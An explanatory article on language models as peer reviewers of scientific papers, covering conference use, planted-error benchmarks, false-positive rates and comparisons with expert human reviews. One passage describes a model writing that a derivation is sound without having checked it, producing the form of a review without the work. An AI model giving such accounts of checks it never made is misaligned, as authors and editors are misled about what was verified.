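# Single language models as reviewers of scientific work: failure modes and independent checking

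## What a language model does when it reviews a paper

In peer review, researchers, most of them unpaid, read a colleague's paper before publication and report on it to a journal editor or conference committee. Their reports should catch errors before other scientists build on them, assess how much the result matters and tell the authors what to fix. The editor or committee uses the reports to decide whether to publish. A review can do some of these jobs without the others. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, describe a Harvard service called rapidPeer, which pays experts to comment on drafts and tells them to help the author revise, and not to dwell on whether the paper suits a particular journal.

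A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a paper and a request for a referee report, it writes one as the continuation.

### Who uses AI reviews

Machine learning conferences have gone furthest in using language models to review papers, partly because they receive an overwhelming number of submissions. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. In late 2025 its organisers added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. These reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace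 any human reviewers.

Much other use of language models in reviewing goes unlabelled. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The estimate comes from the company's own product, but in a control run on the conference's 2022 reviews, the detector classed no human-written review as fully AI-generated. ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output.

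Some reviewers use language models even when their use is banned. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which handled over 24,000 papers, assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited all use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under that policy said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used one anyway. Authors can also get feedback from a language model. In September 2026, ICLR (2026) offered them private feedback from a Google tool, and the conference's reviewers never see that feedback.

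### From the PDF to the report

In the simplest arrangement, a single-model reviewer, one language model reads a paper and writes the whole review, with no other model, tool or person checking it. King and Worthington, for example, gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, an anonymised manuscript with its figures and tables. They used the guidelines that rapidPeer's human reviewers receive as its instructions. The model had no tools and wrote each review in one isolated call, meaning one request and one reply.

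The paper must first be put into a form the model can accept. A PDF file mostly records where marks go on a page, so software must extract the text, send the model pictures of the pages, or do both. The AAAI organisers did both, using a character-recognition program to turn each PDF into plain text with simple codes for mathematics and tables. People who received the reviews still complained of misread equations and tables, so an objection to an equation may be the result of a bad transcription. Some systems also leave out the end of a long paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public service, reads only the first 15 pages, so it cannot find a mistake in a later appendix.

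The model then receives its instructions, or prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two extremes. Their free-form prompt was a single sentence that asked for a report "as if you were a journal referee" and did not say what to check. Their structured prompt was 978 lines long and described the kinds of error to look for and how to look for them. Many users paste in a journal's or conference's reviewer guidelines, which fall between these extremes.

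The model then writes the report piece by piece, with each piece depending on the paper, the prompt and the text so far. Many current models produce some working, usually called reasoning, before they start on the report. The report typically has a summary, a list of strengths, a list of weaknesses and, if requested in the prompt, a score. Because the process is partly random, the same model can produce different reports on the same paper, which is one reason studies sometimes collect several. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment that collected three reviews of every manuscript at each setting of each model, with scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

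That is the end of the procedure. No later step compares the report with the paper, recomputes a number or opens a reference.

A good deal of the research may never have reached the model at all. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals along with everything the authors had submitted. Supplementary materials accompanied 83% of the papers and source code 74%. The median paper came with two supplementary files and 18 code files, and one came with 8,285. A model that receives only the main manuscript cannot discover that the code does something other than what the methods section describes, and without the data it cannot recompute a result. Nor does it have the cited papers, only whatever it retains of them from training. (Human reviewers short of time often skip the code and the references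 too, as Kim and colleagues note. But they could open them. In King and Worthington's comparison the human reviewers had access to supplementary files and the model did not.)

### Why a fluent report is no proof of a check

A language model can reproduce the form of a referee report without doing the work behind it. For example, it can write "The derivation in Section 3 is sound" after going through the derivation line by line in its reasoning, or it can write the same sentence without checking, because referee reports tend to include such sentences at that point.

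Single models do check some things. They find real errors by reading alone, sometimes most of those that researchers have hidden in a paper. But a reader of the model's report cannot tell which statements rest on a check. Zubeldia and colleagues describe the correctness of a single model call on any given equation as "opaque and non-reproducible", whereas anyone can inspect a calculation in code and run it again.

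An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it can take an action, such as running a program or searching the web, receive the result and choose its next step. Kim and colleagues ran their AI reviewers this way, with access to the paper's files, a command line and web search. One review criticized a physics paper because its code passes a matrix to a standard solver with no safeguard for singular matrices, which have no inverse. The review added that the code fails in a small test with such a matrix. A single call to a language model could have produced that statement without running anything, whereas an agent can run the test, and its log shows whether it did.

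An agent that has tools does not always use them, however. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a Python environment and access to the preprint server arXiv. With the one-sentence prompt, the agent read the PDF and replied, as a single call would have done. With the 978-line prompt, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts over the course of the astrophysics papers, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. In contrast, a second version of King and Worthington's reviewer, which had web access and a purpose-built prompt, searched the web for every review, 12.4 times on average. An author can therefore learn little about a reviewing service from the label "agent", and far more from the log of what it ran and opened.

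The AAAI system was more than a single-model reviewer in this sense. It took the model through five stages, each aimed at a different kind of weakness, with a code interpreter for two of them and web search for another. The model then criticised its own draft and revised it. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues also ran a single-prompt version, which resembles what a reviewer gets by pasting a paper into a chatbot.

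### Three ways to grade an AI reviewer

Researchers have mostly asked whether a model's scores or accept-or-reject decisions match those of human reviewers. Clanuwat (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, objects that evaluation has focused on imitating human reviews and neglected the purpose of peer review. The comparison is easy to make because conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews and decisions. But it relies on human decisions being stable, and two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, suggest that they are not very stable.

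In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023), who repeated the experiment in 2021. In the repeat, 882 duplicated papers were still under review when the first reports went out. One set of committees accepted 206 of them and the other accepted 195, but both accepted only 99 of the same papers. On average, each set did not accept 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

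The same data look better as an overall agreement rate, because most papers get rejected and the committees often agreed on those. They gave the same verdict on 77% of papers, but rejecting every paper unread would also have matched the committees' decisions about 77% of the time. A model's raw agreement with conference decisions therefore means little without a comparison to such a trivial strategy.

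Human reviewers agree more often than they would by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Counting disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline as agreements lowers the 23% to 16%. The committees' average scores also correlated at 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A large departure from human decisions is therefore still informative. In the experiment that Verma describes, four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 manuscripts from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter. The four were mostly older models, but their verdicts would be useless for selecting papers. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found something closer to the opposite when four more recent models reviewed 200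 articles that leading journals had already published. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection.

Even perfect agreement on recommendations would not measure the content of the reviews. Kim and colleagues observe that two reviews can make the same recommendation but name entirely different problems. For example, a model might reject a flawed paper only because of its typos.

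Researchers can test a reviewer without relying on human verdicts by planting errors, which means deliberately putting known mistakes into a paper to see whether the reviewer finds them. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer identifies. Zubeldia and colleagues had a language model plant errors in the source files of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100, and each altered copy contained at most four. A panel of three models from different companies then decided whether each review had identified each error.

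A reviewer that objects to everything would score well on detection rate alone. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also submitted a clean copy of each paper, with no planted errors, and calculated a false-positive rate, the share of a reviewer's objections to clean copies that the judges found clearly wrong. The judges had to check each objection because a clean copy still contains whatever mistakes its authors made. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false positives.

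Planted errors cannot show how a reviewer handles the mistakes scientists actually make. Litvak states that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues give a similar warning about their own set. The method also favours faults that fit in a sentence or an equation. A lack of novelty or a wrong choice of experiment is much harder to plant, and Zubeldia and colleagues leave such matters out because there is generally no agreed right answer.

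Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 review items, written by humans and by AI systems, on papers in the scientists' own fields. A review item is one criticism of one aspect of a paper. The raters first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The rating took 469 hours, and the time required is the main reason such studies are rare.

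Experts also disagree with one another, most of all about how significant a criticism is, which tests with planted errors don't answer. A second scientist independently rated the items on 27 of the 82 papers. The two raters agreed on correctness for 86% of the items, but on significance, which had three levels, for only 60%. A small difference between two reviewers in how significant their criticisms are could therefore be due to who did the rating.

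Experts rate only the criticisms that a reviewer wrote down, so their ratings also don't reflect what the reviewer missed. If a model makes four correct, important and well-supported points about a paper but overlooks an error that invalidates the paper, all four points still get full marks.

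## How many planted errors a single model finds

A single model finds between about a tenth and about four-fifths of the errors planted in a set of papers, depending on the model and the instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues measured this range by giving the same altered papers to three commercial models with different instructions.

### Planting and counting the errors

The astrophysics preprints in their test all date from 22 April 2026 and the machine-learning ones from 15 July 2026. Every model's training data ends before both dates, so no model could have memorised the correct text. No paper is longer than 20 pages.

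Each paper has three altered copies. Every copy contains one numerical error, one mathematical error, one citation error and one "general" error, a category that ranges from typos to contradictions between sections. Across the three copies, each type appears once at each severity (subtle, clear and blatant), making twelve errors per paper. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the three mathematical errors, so the total is 357 instead of 360.

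The model that plants the errors receives the paper's LaTeX source and a description of the kind of error wanted, then proposes one edit. A program accepts the edit only if the passage to be replaced occurs exactly once in the source, the new text differs from the old, the citation markers are unchanged, and the altered paper still compiles.

Three of the planted errors give an idea of the difficulty:

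- **Numerical.** A paper on gravitational waves reports a speedup of about 200 times, "from about 13 hours to 4 minutes". The altered copy has 6 minutes. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, so the speedup would now be 130 times, and a reader can find the mistake with one division.
- **Mathematical.** A cosmology paper uses the Lorentz factor γ from special relativity, with γ² = 1/(1 − v²). The altered copy has γ² = 1/√(1 − v²). The right-hand side is now γ and not γ², which anyone who remembers the formula can see.
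- **Consistency.** The same cosmology paper defines τ as the duration of the expanding phase of the universe. In one copy a sentence calls it the duration of the contracting phase. The sentence reads perfectly well alone, and only a comparison with other passages shows that it is wrong.

Three judging models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, receive each review together with the list of planted errors. The majority verdict stands unless the judges are unsure, in which case a further call includes the full PDF. Judging is much easier than reviewing because the judges have the answers. They were unanimous on 93.5% of first-round verdicts and showed no bias towards reviews by models from their own company.

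One of the researchers also graded every review of one randomly chosen astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. On the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The detection rate on that paper was 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's, so the published rates may be a few points too high.

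### The same request to three models

With the one-sentence free-form prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. On the machine-learning papers, they found 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%, respectively. The margins of error are roughly 6 to 9 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between the best and worst models. Researchers who paste the same manuscript into different chatbots can therefore get reviews of very different quality, although all of them will look like referee reports.

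Most of the gap comes from errors in numbers and equations. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors and 74% of the mathematical ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 13% and 2%. The gap was smaller for general errors, of which GPT-5.5 found 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 27%. All three models missed at least 70% of the citation errors in both fields.

The severity of an error also affects whether a model finds it, though less consistently than the labels suggest. GPT-5.5 with the free-form prompt found 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics, such as a figure in the abstract that differs from the body in its second decimal, and all of the blatant ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the errors even when they were blatant. General errors did not follow the same pattern. On the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers together found 71% of the subtle general errors,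 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones are typos, broken references and slips in notation, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones include a methods section that disagrees with the results. These cosmetic errors make up one in twelve of all planted errors, so every total includes some credit for proofreading.

Training a model on human reviews does not by itself teach it to find errors. OpenReviewer-8B, an open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. It is far smaller than the three commercial models, so its size may explain the low scores as much as its training does.

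### Asking for errors

The idea that a model finds more errors when asked to look for them goes back at least to *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023). In a pilot, targeted questions got far more useful answers than a request to write a review. Liu and Shah then wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. When told to check whether the claims were valid, GPT-4 found the error in 7 of the papers.

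That count was generous, because Liu and Shah collected nine responses per paper, three for each of three prompts, and counted the error as found if any one response caught it. With three responses per prompt, GPT-4 caught 5 errors when asked directly to find them, 6 when the request included a worked example, and 7 when given the text a few sentences at a time. In the six papers where it failed, the text did not include a full proof, so it would have needed outside knowledge to see that the claim was false. Eight other models of the time, given the direct request, found none of the 13 errors.

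Zubeldia and colleagues tested the same idea on whole papers. Their 978-line structured prompt both names the kinds of error and explains how to look for them, so they also wrote a 471-word prompt that only names the four kinds, with a brief example of each. The table gives the percentage detection rates on the altered copies and false-positive rates on the clean copies.

| Model | Prompt | Astrophysics: detected | Astrophysics: false positives | Machine learning: detected | Machine learning: false positives |
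|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5 | 8.7 | 63.9 | 9.2 |
| | 471 words | 68.9 | 17.1 | 76.1 | 21.4 |
| | 978 lines | 61.3 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7 | 1.0 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| | 471 words | 52.5 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 10.9 |
| | 978 lines | 53.3 | 5.2 | 72.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| | 471 words | 20.9 | 27.3 | 48.9 | 21.4 |
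| | 978 lines | 37.3 | 5.6 | 51.1 | 22.7 |

Naming the kinds of error accounts for most of the improvement. The 471-word prompt raised detection for every model in both fields, by 8 to 16 points in astrophysics and 12 to 38 in machine learning. The much longer prompt raised detection much further only for Gemini 3.1 Pro in astrophysics. GPT-5.5 lost most of its gain in astrophysics with the longer prompt.

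The free-form prompt gave weak results partly because the reports it produced contain hardly any objections to equations or numbers. When the instructions told Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine the mathematics, its detection rate for mathematical errors in astrophysics rose from 2% to 41%, so it could evidently detect many of the errors it had not reported before. It still found far fewer than GPT-5.5, and no prompt closed the gap between the two models.

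### The price in false alarms

More scrutiny also produces more wrong objections. In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt raised the false-positive rate from 1–9% to 17–27%, and most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics. The longer prompt, which gave detailed instructions on how to look for errors, brought the rate back down to 3–6%, and this was the main benefit of those instructions in astrophysics. They had no such benefit on the machine-learning papers, where both prompts gave rates of 11–23%.

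The percentage of objections that are wrong can rise even when the number of wrong objections falls. With the free-form prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 (9.2%) were clearly wrong. With the 978-line prompt, it raised 69, of which 9 (13.0%) were clearly wrong. The percentage rose because the longer prompt roughly halved the number of general objections, which are rarely wrong.

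Objections to mathematics deserve the most suspicion. Across all the capable reviewers in the experiment, including the agents, 30% of mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those to clean machine-learning papers were clearly wrong, compared with 3% of general objections. An author whose paper does contain a wrong equation should see a smaller share of wrong objections, because the clean papers had no planted error to find. Still, a machine-learning author who gets an objection to an equation from one of these models should work through the equation again before changing it.

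The false-positive rates are also less certain than the detection rates. A clean copy has no answer key, and the judges of general objections agreed only moderately, with correlations between their verdicts of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for the judges of planted errors. To judge mathematical objections, Zubeldia and colleagues relied on computer algebra run by part of their own reviewing system. They did not compare any of these verdicts with a human's, and they excluded from the count every objection whose status remained ambiguous.

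### What the rates mean for one paper

Suppose a paper contains four errors and the reviewer has a 61.3% chance of finding each, which is the rate for GPT-5.5 with the structured prompt in astrophysics. If finding one error has no bearing on finding another, the chance of finding all four is

0.613 × 0.613 × 0.613 × 0.613 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14%. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's free-form rate of 11.9%, the chance of missing any given error is 88.1%, and the chance of missing all four is 0.881⁴ ≈ 0.60. So the better reviewer leaves at least one error in the paper about six times out of seven, and the worse one usually finds nothing at all.

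The assumption of independence fits the data. Zubeldia and colleagues compared how much the number of detections varied from paper to paper with how much it would vary if each detection were a separate toss of a weighted coin. The ratio, averaged over ten reviewers in astrophysics, was 1.04, where 1 would be exact agreement. They also checked whether a blatant error draws attention away from others in the same copy, and found no measurable effect. (Every copy had four errors, so they could not test whether a lone error is easier or harder to find.)

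The four errors are not equally easy to find, contrary to the other assumption. Each altered copy has one error of each type, and GPT-5.5 with the structured prompt found only 18% of the citation errors, compared with 73% to 80% of the other types. Multiplying its rates for the four types gives it about an 8% chance of finding all four errors in a copy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a separate rate for each type hardly changes the result, and the chance of finding none stays at about 59%.

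A model that finds one real mistake in a paper is about as likely to miss the next one as if it had found nothing, so the first catch is little evidence that the rest of the paper is correct. An author who corrects that mistake may still feel that the paper has passed a careful check.

### Three benchmarks with different kinds of error

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up of 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. They come from 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, some of which appear twice, with errors written by two different models. To plant an error, a language model lists the paper's main claims, then rewrites one or more passages so that a claim no longer holds but the text stays coherent. To make the test hard, Xi, Rao and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the same model to find each error and discarded those it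 found. After this check and an earlier filter for errors that looked too easy, 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5 remained.

The models then read the altered PDF, with instructions to look for errors and not to write a review. They could return up to ten passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, including the planted error in its list for 39.1% of the altered papers. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 followed with 35.2%, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 20% and 23%. Part of GPT-5's lead came from making more guesses, since it typically returned nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four. When only the first passage counted, GPT-5's rate fell to 9.0%, and none of the models would be much help to someone with time to check only one passage per paper.

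GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors it had planted, although a copy of it had missed all of them during filtering. This shows how much a single attempt depends on chance, but part of the difference may arise because the filter was graded more strictly than the test and used a different format, the LaTeX source.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant 10 to 20 errors in each of 220 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had selected for oral presentation. More than ten errors per paper passed quality control. They include inconsistencies, overstated claims, faulty logic in the method and missing disclosures. On a subset of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single pass over each paper. It found about 62% when it instead went through each paper section by section, with a summary of the whole paper. Overstated claims were among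 the hardest errors to find, and errors in the abstract were harder to find than those anywhere else.

GPT-5 scored 39% on one benchmark and 51% on the other, at least partly because the benchmarks filtered their errors differently. Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a strong model had already missed, while Tu and colleagues discarded only errors that had failed or looked implausible. Neither score estimates the share of ordinary mistakes that GPT-5 would find in an ordinary paper.

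Tu and colleagues also tested whether planted errors change a reviewer's score. They ran a widely used AI reviewing pipeline on original and corrupted versions of conference papers, with scores out of 10. With GPT-5 as the reviewer, the average overall score fell from 7.27 for the originals to 6.63 or 6.41, depending on which model had planted the errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 8.20 to 7.78 or 7.48. More than ten errors per paper therefore lowered the average score by less than one point. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the corrupted papers higher than GPT-5 rated the originals, so a single model's score is a poor guide to whether a paper contains errors.

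Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, built the third benchmark, which Teo, Clanuwat and colleagues describe in *Beyond Imitation*. It contains 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers, with one contradiction in each altered copy. A language model first maps each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, with links showing what supports what. A contradiction can then be graded by the number of links between it and the paper's main claim. In one example, the improved algorithms keep "the same computational complexity" as the old ones in the original text but have a higher complexity in the altered text, which would defeat their purpose.

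Here the systems had to write a review, as they would in practice, and got credit only if the review pointed out the contradiction. A simple reviewer built on GPT-4.1 caught only 6.4% of the contradictions. The same reviewer caught 16.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, but some of the gain may be because only the GPT-4.1 version cut off long papers. Sakana AI's own reviewer, which also uses Claude Sonnet 4, caught 28.3%. It works in three passes, first outlining the paper, then reading it critically and finally writing the review. Combining the passes into a single prompt lowered the rate by only about 3.5 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model to understand the paper before judging it.

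The rate rose to 41.0% when each paper received four reviews and only one had to catch the contradiction. However, the benchmark does not count false alarms, and someone who reads four reviews has four sets of objections to check.

Contradictions were much harder to catch the further they were from the main claim. A single review by Sakana AI's system caught 61% of those in a main claim, 32% of those one link away and 4% of those five links away, so a wrong setting deep in the methods section is likely to be missed. This is probably because authors repeat their main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction there clashes with several passages, while an experimental setting may appear only once. A review also has room for only a few points, and a sensible reviewer uses them for what matters most.

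### From planted errors to real ones

Real mistakes may be harder to find than these planted ones, because planted errors can leave traces. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions in the Sakana AI benchmark and judged that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

Teo and colleagues also report a test on real errors, using 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv with a comment giving the reason. Sakana AI's three-pass reviewer named exactly the problem in the comment for 16.1% of the papers, and a similar problem for 26.1%. The simple GPT-4.1 reviewer's rates were 2.4% and 5.2%. Many of these papers are long and come from mathematics or physics, while the reviewers were built for machine learning conferences. The three-pass reviewer did worse on longer papers. By the looser standard, it succeeded on 32%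 of the papers with up to 10 pages and on 14% of those with 21 to 30. Some comments are also vague. In one case, the comment was only that a lemma had a flaw, and the judge gave no credit to a review that had questioned that lemma. The low rates therefore probably have several causes, but they give no reason to think that real errors are easier to find than planted ones.

A model that is good at finding one kind of planted error may not be good at finding another. After Tu and colleagues trained a small open model on their planted errors, it found 57.1% of the errors in sections of papers it had not seen. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same model on their own 30 preprints, where it found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. Whole papers are harder than single sections, and the errors differed in kind, but a drop of that size suggests that the model had learned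 to recognise the errors of one benchmark rather than errors in general. The same may be true of a model whose developer advertises a high detection rate on its own test.

The samples are also narrow. Each of the two preprint sets has 15 papers from a single day, and the other three benchmarks draw on computer science, almost all of it machine learning. These samples provide little evidence about detection rates in medicine, history or economics.

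These figures go out of date quickly. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often failed to report any errors, and replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found 21.5% of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newer models may well find more. Zubeldia and colleagues have published their planted errors and grading code, so anyone can test a newer model on the same papers, but a model trained on that release may already have seen the answers.

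## How model reviews compare with expert human reviews

A model that misses many of a paper's errors may still write a more useful report than an expert would. In the strongest comparison so far, from October 2026, the model's report beat the human one almost every time.

### Claude against paid reviewers

King and Worthington used every eligible submission to Harvard's rapidPeer service from 2019 to 2026, which gave them 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews (ten manuscripts had two). The human reviewers worked under unusually good conditions, so they were presumably harder to beat than ordinary journal referees. Experts in the field picked them from other universities, the service paid them well, and they knew that good work would probably lead to another paid review. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving their review, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

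Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools (the matched condition) and once with web search and a purpose-built prompt (the tuned condition). According to *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, the tuned prompt instructed the model to start with the two or three most important problems and to cite only papers it had found online.

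The main judge was GPT-5.5, which was not grading its own developer's work. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judge saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. GPT-5.5 preferred the tuned AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order, so neither review won. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy that makes no practical difference.

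On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews averaged 8.7 and the human reviews 6.0. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas. According to 新智元, the AI review won every decided comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. The human reviews scored lowest on figures and tables, averaging 2.95, partly because many did not mention the figures. The result on sources depended on web search, without which Claude won only 62% of those comparisons.

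In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The sample is small, and three verdicts on the same pair are not independent. Still, the editors agreed with the AI judge, GPT-5.5, slightly more often (87%) than with one another (80%), so its preferences were not obviously unusual.

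### Testing the result for bias

An AI judge might prefer longer reviews, or text that sounds like a model wrote it. King and Worthington tested the first possibility by keeping only the 44 pairs with similar word counts, and the AI review won all 44. To test the second, they had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. The rewritten reviews still never won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87.

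Other checks produced similar results. When Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, the AI reviews won more than 90% of the comparisons whichever model was judging. Claude's no-tools reviews scored 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier, whose published versions it might have seen in training, and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026. The judge had originally seen only the two reviews, so King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the full manuscript, and the AI review again won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

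These checks deal with style better than with substance. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that AI models reason similarly, so two models may give weight to the same things in a paper, even after the prose is rewritten. Li adds that the editors could not really judge scientific depth because they had not read the manuscripts as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would; in fact, they had not read them at all. Without the manuscript, an editor can tell whether a review is specific, well organised and courteous, but not whether its main objection is right.

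Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections from readers of the paper and its appendix, including that a language model drew up the areas of comparison, that nearly all the papers were quantitative, and that the editors may not have known the fields. The last two limit how far the result extends, and King and Worthington say that more evidence is needed outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclose a conflict of interest, having helped to create rapidPeer and operate it, though the result hardly favors the service, since its reviewers did worse in the comparison.

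These objections do not fully explain the result. Bias alone could explain it only if models from two companies and three human editors all favoured the same empty qualities, even in reviews of equal length and style. It seems more likely that the AI reviews were more thorough. Erz, a critic of the paper, uses language models to find remaining problems in drafts before showing them to colleagues, and considers the models excellent at reviewing.

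### Two counts of wrong statements

King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews described the manuscripts accurately. For this check, they used the matched AI reviews, which were written without tools. A model split each review into separate claims and compared every claim with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a complaint that a paper has no robustness tests would be wrong if Section 5 reported them.

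By this standard, the checking model found an error in 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%). The human experts had agreed to read the whole paper, but they still misdescribed it about three times as often as the AI did. Even so, 37.1% of the AI reviews contained at least one wrong claim, compared with 64.2% of the human reviews. King and Worthington had people recheck 90 of the verdicts. The people agreed with 87, and in the other three the checking model had wrongly marked a claim by Claude as false.

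The tuned reviews cited 651 works with a standard identifier, and all of them exist. The model that wrote these reviews had web search and strict instructions to use it, so this result does not apply to a model citing from memory.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite about accuracy. Their AI reviewers raised more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The two studies used different models and fields, and Kim and colleagues compared the models with the top-rated human instead of the average one. The studies also differed in what they counted as an error. King and Worthington did not count a claim as an error if the manuscript alone could not settle it. For example, a reviewer might demand a control that specialists know to be pointless. Nothing in the manuscript contradicts that demand, so it would pass King and Worthington's check, but a scientist from the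 field would mark it as incorrect.

### Rating one criticism at a time

In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists rated each criticism in human and AI reviews for correctness, significance and evidence. The human reviews were the official first-round reports, up to three per paper, that *Nature* and its sister journals had published with the papers. The AI reviewers were agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and they had more material than a single-model reviewer that sees only the manuscript.

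GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three scored higher than the lowest-rated human on every criterion. The top-rated human is a demanding standard because an editor choosing referees cannot know in advance which reviewer will be rated highest.

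GPT-5.2 therefore won despite making more incorrect criticisms, because its correct ones were more often significant and better supported. Its reviews can be very useful to an author, but someone who knows the field has to pick out the incorrect criticisms.

The format also helped the models. Kim and colleagues told them to raise at most five items per paper and to support each with quotations, and the models averaged 4.2 items. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8, and one raised 72. A human who adds a small but correct suggestion about a figure may lower their average score per item, even though the author would rather have the suggestion. The models' advantage disappears when whole reviews are compared. The project page from Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers work, reports that GPT-5.2's full review matched or exceeded the top-rated human's on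 48.6% of the papers, so it was worse on slightly more than half.

A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the issues in a given human review, about the same as another human reviewer did (25.8%). About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms didn't match any in the human reviews, but the AI reviewers repeated one another much more than human reviewers did.

### Where the models go wrong

Kim and colleagues used the scientists' written comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the model reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from three of these weaknesses.

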